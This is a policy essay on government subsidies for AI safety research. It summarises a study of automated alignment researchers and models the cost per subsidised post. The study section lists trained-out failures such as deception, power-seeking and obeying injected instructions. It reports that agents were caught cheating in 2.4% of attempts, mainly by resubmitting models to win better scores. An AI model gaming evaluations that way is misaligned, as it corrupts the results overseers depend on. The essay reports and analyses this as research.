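Defenders of such research reply that developers use safer methods only if those methods are practical. If a method makes a model much less useful, a company racing its competitors will probably not adopt it. Research that reduces this loss of usefulness may therefore prevent more harm than research on a safer model that nobody releases.

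This is a good reason for safety teams to do work with commercial benefits, but a weaker reason to subsidise that work, because companies already have a commercial motive to do it. The subsidy would be better spent on making protections against rare disasters practical enough for companies to use. For example, a researcher might make a bioweapons filter block fewer harmless biology questions.

### Automated alignment researchers

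The Superalignment team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could research how to make other AI systems behave as intended. Jan Hendrik Kirchner was among the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In August 2026, he and two colleagues published a study of automated alignment researchers at Anthropic.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models:

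- agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy)
- complying with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool results
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting flaws in how a task measures success
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate system scored the result. The agents saw one another's results and could build on them.

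The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 40% to 85% would close 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one test it failed to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

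According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved results on a test they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For seven of the failures, the study collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

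But Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good a method is. If 150 methods all deserved a score of 60 and random error typically moved each score by 5 points, the best would score about 73. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that people at frontier developers might have produced stronger ideas.

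Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. This comparison needs care because the 20% is an average over six people's proposals, while the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is impressive, but Sonnet was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

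An earlier Anthropic experiment gives reason for caution about such results. Nine copies of Claude beat a human team at training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, but The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared in production. The August study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

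### Whether a human post becomes more or less valuable

Hiring a person to propose and test fixes to measurable failures looks like poor value. Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A 25% subsidy would reduce that to $112.50, still about 28 times the cost of an agent. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding model training, while one person working for eight hours cost up to $1,200.

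But people still had to choose the failures and decide how to measure them. These choices mattered a lot because methods the agents developed against a single test did not work well on others. Good tests become more valuable when agents can quickly try 150 methods against them.

People also have to check the agents' work. The study's monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

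Some research has no good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, so a developer might wrongly conclude that its next model was safe, even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

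Automation therefore probably lowers the value of posts for people who adjust training methods, and raises the value of posts for people who design tests, look for unknown failures and check surprising results. A subsidy that treats all these posts alike will increasingly pay for work that agents could do. A developer that replaced ten researchers with agents would also lose $1.25 million a year in subsidies, even if it did more safety research as a result.

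Extending the subsidy to computing power would remove this bias towards employing people, but it would be expensive and easy to abuse. For the researcher who uses 100 chips, a 25% subsidy would cost another $547,500 a year, on top of $125,000 for the salary. The company could also use the same chips overnight to train a more capable model. Even with honest records, it may be unclear which training runs count as safety work, since several of the ten failures in Anthropic's study also annoy paying customers and fixing them would improve the product.

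Large developers already have the chips, but the Superalignment team lacked priority in using them. For these companies, a minimum amount of compute for each subsidised post seems better than a payment. Grants for computing make more sense for universities and small evaluators. Some useful work would cost them little. For example, 150 training runs of 30 minutes take 75 chip-hours, which cost less than $200 at the assumed price. Experiments on the largest models would cost far more and would still need a developer's permission.

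### The full cost of an extra post

Some of the 33 posts that remain after displacement may be existing work relabelled as safety work. If a quarter are, which is close to the share of research spending that was relabelled in China, 25 posts are net additional. A volume subsidy costs $176 million, or about $7 million per additional post. A subsidy only for posts above the fixed baseline of 1,000 costs $37 million, or about $1.5 million per additional post.

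| Step | Posts |
|---|---|
| Extra posts if pay stayed the same | 120 |
| After pay rises by 11% | 67 |
| After half of the recruits leave a gap at another safety employer | 33 |
| After removing relabelled work | 25 |

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The example assumes that employers' elasticity of demand is 0.4, the elasticity of supply is 0.5, and posts would grow by 20% without the subsidy.

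| Assumption changed | Net additional posts | Cost per post, volume subsidy | Cost per post, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $7.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Elasticity of supply of 0.14 | 12 | $15.6 million | $2.9 million |
| Elasticity of supply of 2.57 | 39 | $4.3 million | $1.0 million |
| 75% of recruits leave a gap elsewhere | 13 | $14.1 million | $3.0 million |
| 25% of recruits leave a gap elsewhere | 38 | $4.7 million | $1.0 million |
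| Half of the remaining posts are relabelled | 17 | $10.6 million | $2.2 million |
| No relabelling | 33 | $5.3 million | $1.1 million |
| Elasticity of demand of 0.2 | 16 | $10.4 million | $2.0 million |
| Elasticity of demand of 0.8 | 35 | $5.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Growth of 50% without the subsidy | 31 | $7.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Growth of 10% without the subsidy | 23 | $7.0 million | $1.0 million |

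The choice between a volume subsidy and a fixed baseline matters most, because it changes the cost nearly fivefold and the government controls it. Among the factors the government can't control, displacement and the supply of people make the biggest difference, each changing the cost about threefold or more. Both depend on how many people outside the field can do the work. Growth matters nearly as much, but only under a fixed baseline.

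These comparisons depend on the ranges. The two supply elasticities come from research on inventors and on wages in research occupations, but the ranges for displacement and relabelling are guesses. Relabelling could also be worse than the table suggests, because companies could claim for existing jobs as well as new recruits. If they relabelled another 100 existing jobs, the cost per net post would rise by 8% under the volume subsidy and by 38%, to about $2 million, under the fixed baseline.

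The errors can also add up. With 20% growth and a fixed baseline, combining the table's least favourable values for supply, demand, displacement and relabelling gives about three net posts, at a cost of $10.4 million each. The most favourable values give 137 posts at about $370,000 each. This range is far too wide for a government to justify announcing a single figure in advance.

None of these figures accounts for the quality of the work. If a shortage of chips or time means that each new person gets only half as much done as an existing researcher, the fixed-baseline cost of a full post's worth of work doubles to about $3 million. Raising the displacement rate from 50% to 75% would have the same effect on cost. A developer could prevent much of the lost output by giving new staff enough compute.

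### Measuring the work instead of the posts

A government could also ask what the subsidised staff produce. Published papers are a poor guide to this, though they are easy to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online post, used a language model to classify developers' publications by title and estimate the share that concerned safety. Readers pointed out that it had missed work on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that developers keep most of their research on language model capabilities private. A company could therefore raise the safety share of its publications just by publishing less about capabilities.

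Three other measures are closer to what a subsidy is meant to achieve:

| Measure | How a company could game it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed before release | Split one test into ten, or choose tests the model will pass | An outside body chooses some tests and counts the hours of work |
| Findings acted on | Report many trivial flaws and fix those | An outside evaluator grades each flaw and repeats the test |
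| Results reused by others | Ask partners to cite or install a tool they don't need | Count only regular use by organisations with no ties to the company |

Counting tests before release requires a clear definition of release. If many of a company's own teams already use the model, a test may come too late to prevent an accident inside the company. The tests should also cover the version that customers receive. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. Such changes may well be harmless, but an evaluator would have to repeat some tests to confirm that.

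The most useful measure is probably whether the company acts on findings, because that depends on managers as well as staff. But a simple percentage could favor the less useful team. Suppose one team reports ten minor flaws and the company fixes nine, while another reports 50, many of them serious, and the company fixes 30. The first team scores 90% and the second 60%, although the second has probably done far more good. A company could also "fix" a flaw by blocking only the exact prompts in the evaluator's report, so the repeat test should use new prompts.

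Reuse by others is harder to fake, and it reflects the benefit to competitors, which a company has little reason to pay for. For example, Anthropic has released the code for its automated researchers, so outsiders could see whether other developers adopt it. But adoption can take years, and evaluators who test for biological weapons risks can't share many of their results. A subsidy that depended heavily on reuse would push companies away from that work.

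Using these measures to decide whether to renew the scheme would be safer than paying companies a set amount for each test or fix. Companies would still have some reason to make their results look good, but they wouldn't be paid for each extra test. Officials could also pick a few subsidised posts at random each year and ask an independent expert to read each employee's work, talk to them in private and find out what the company did with their findings.
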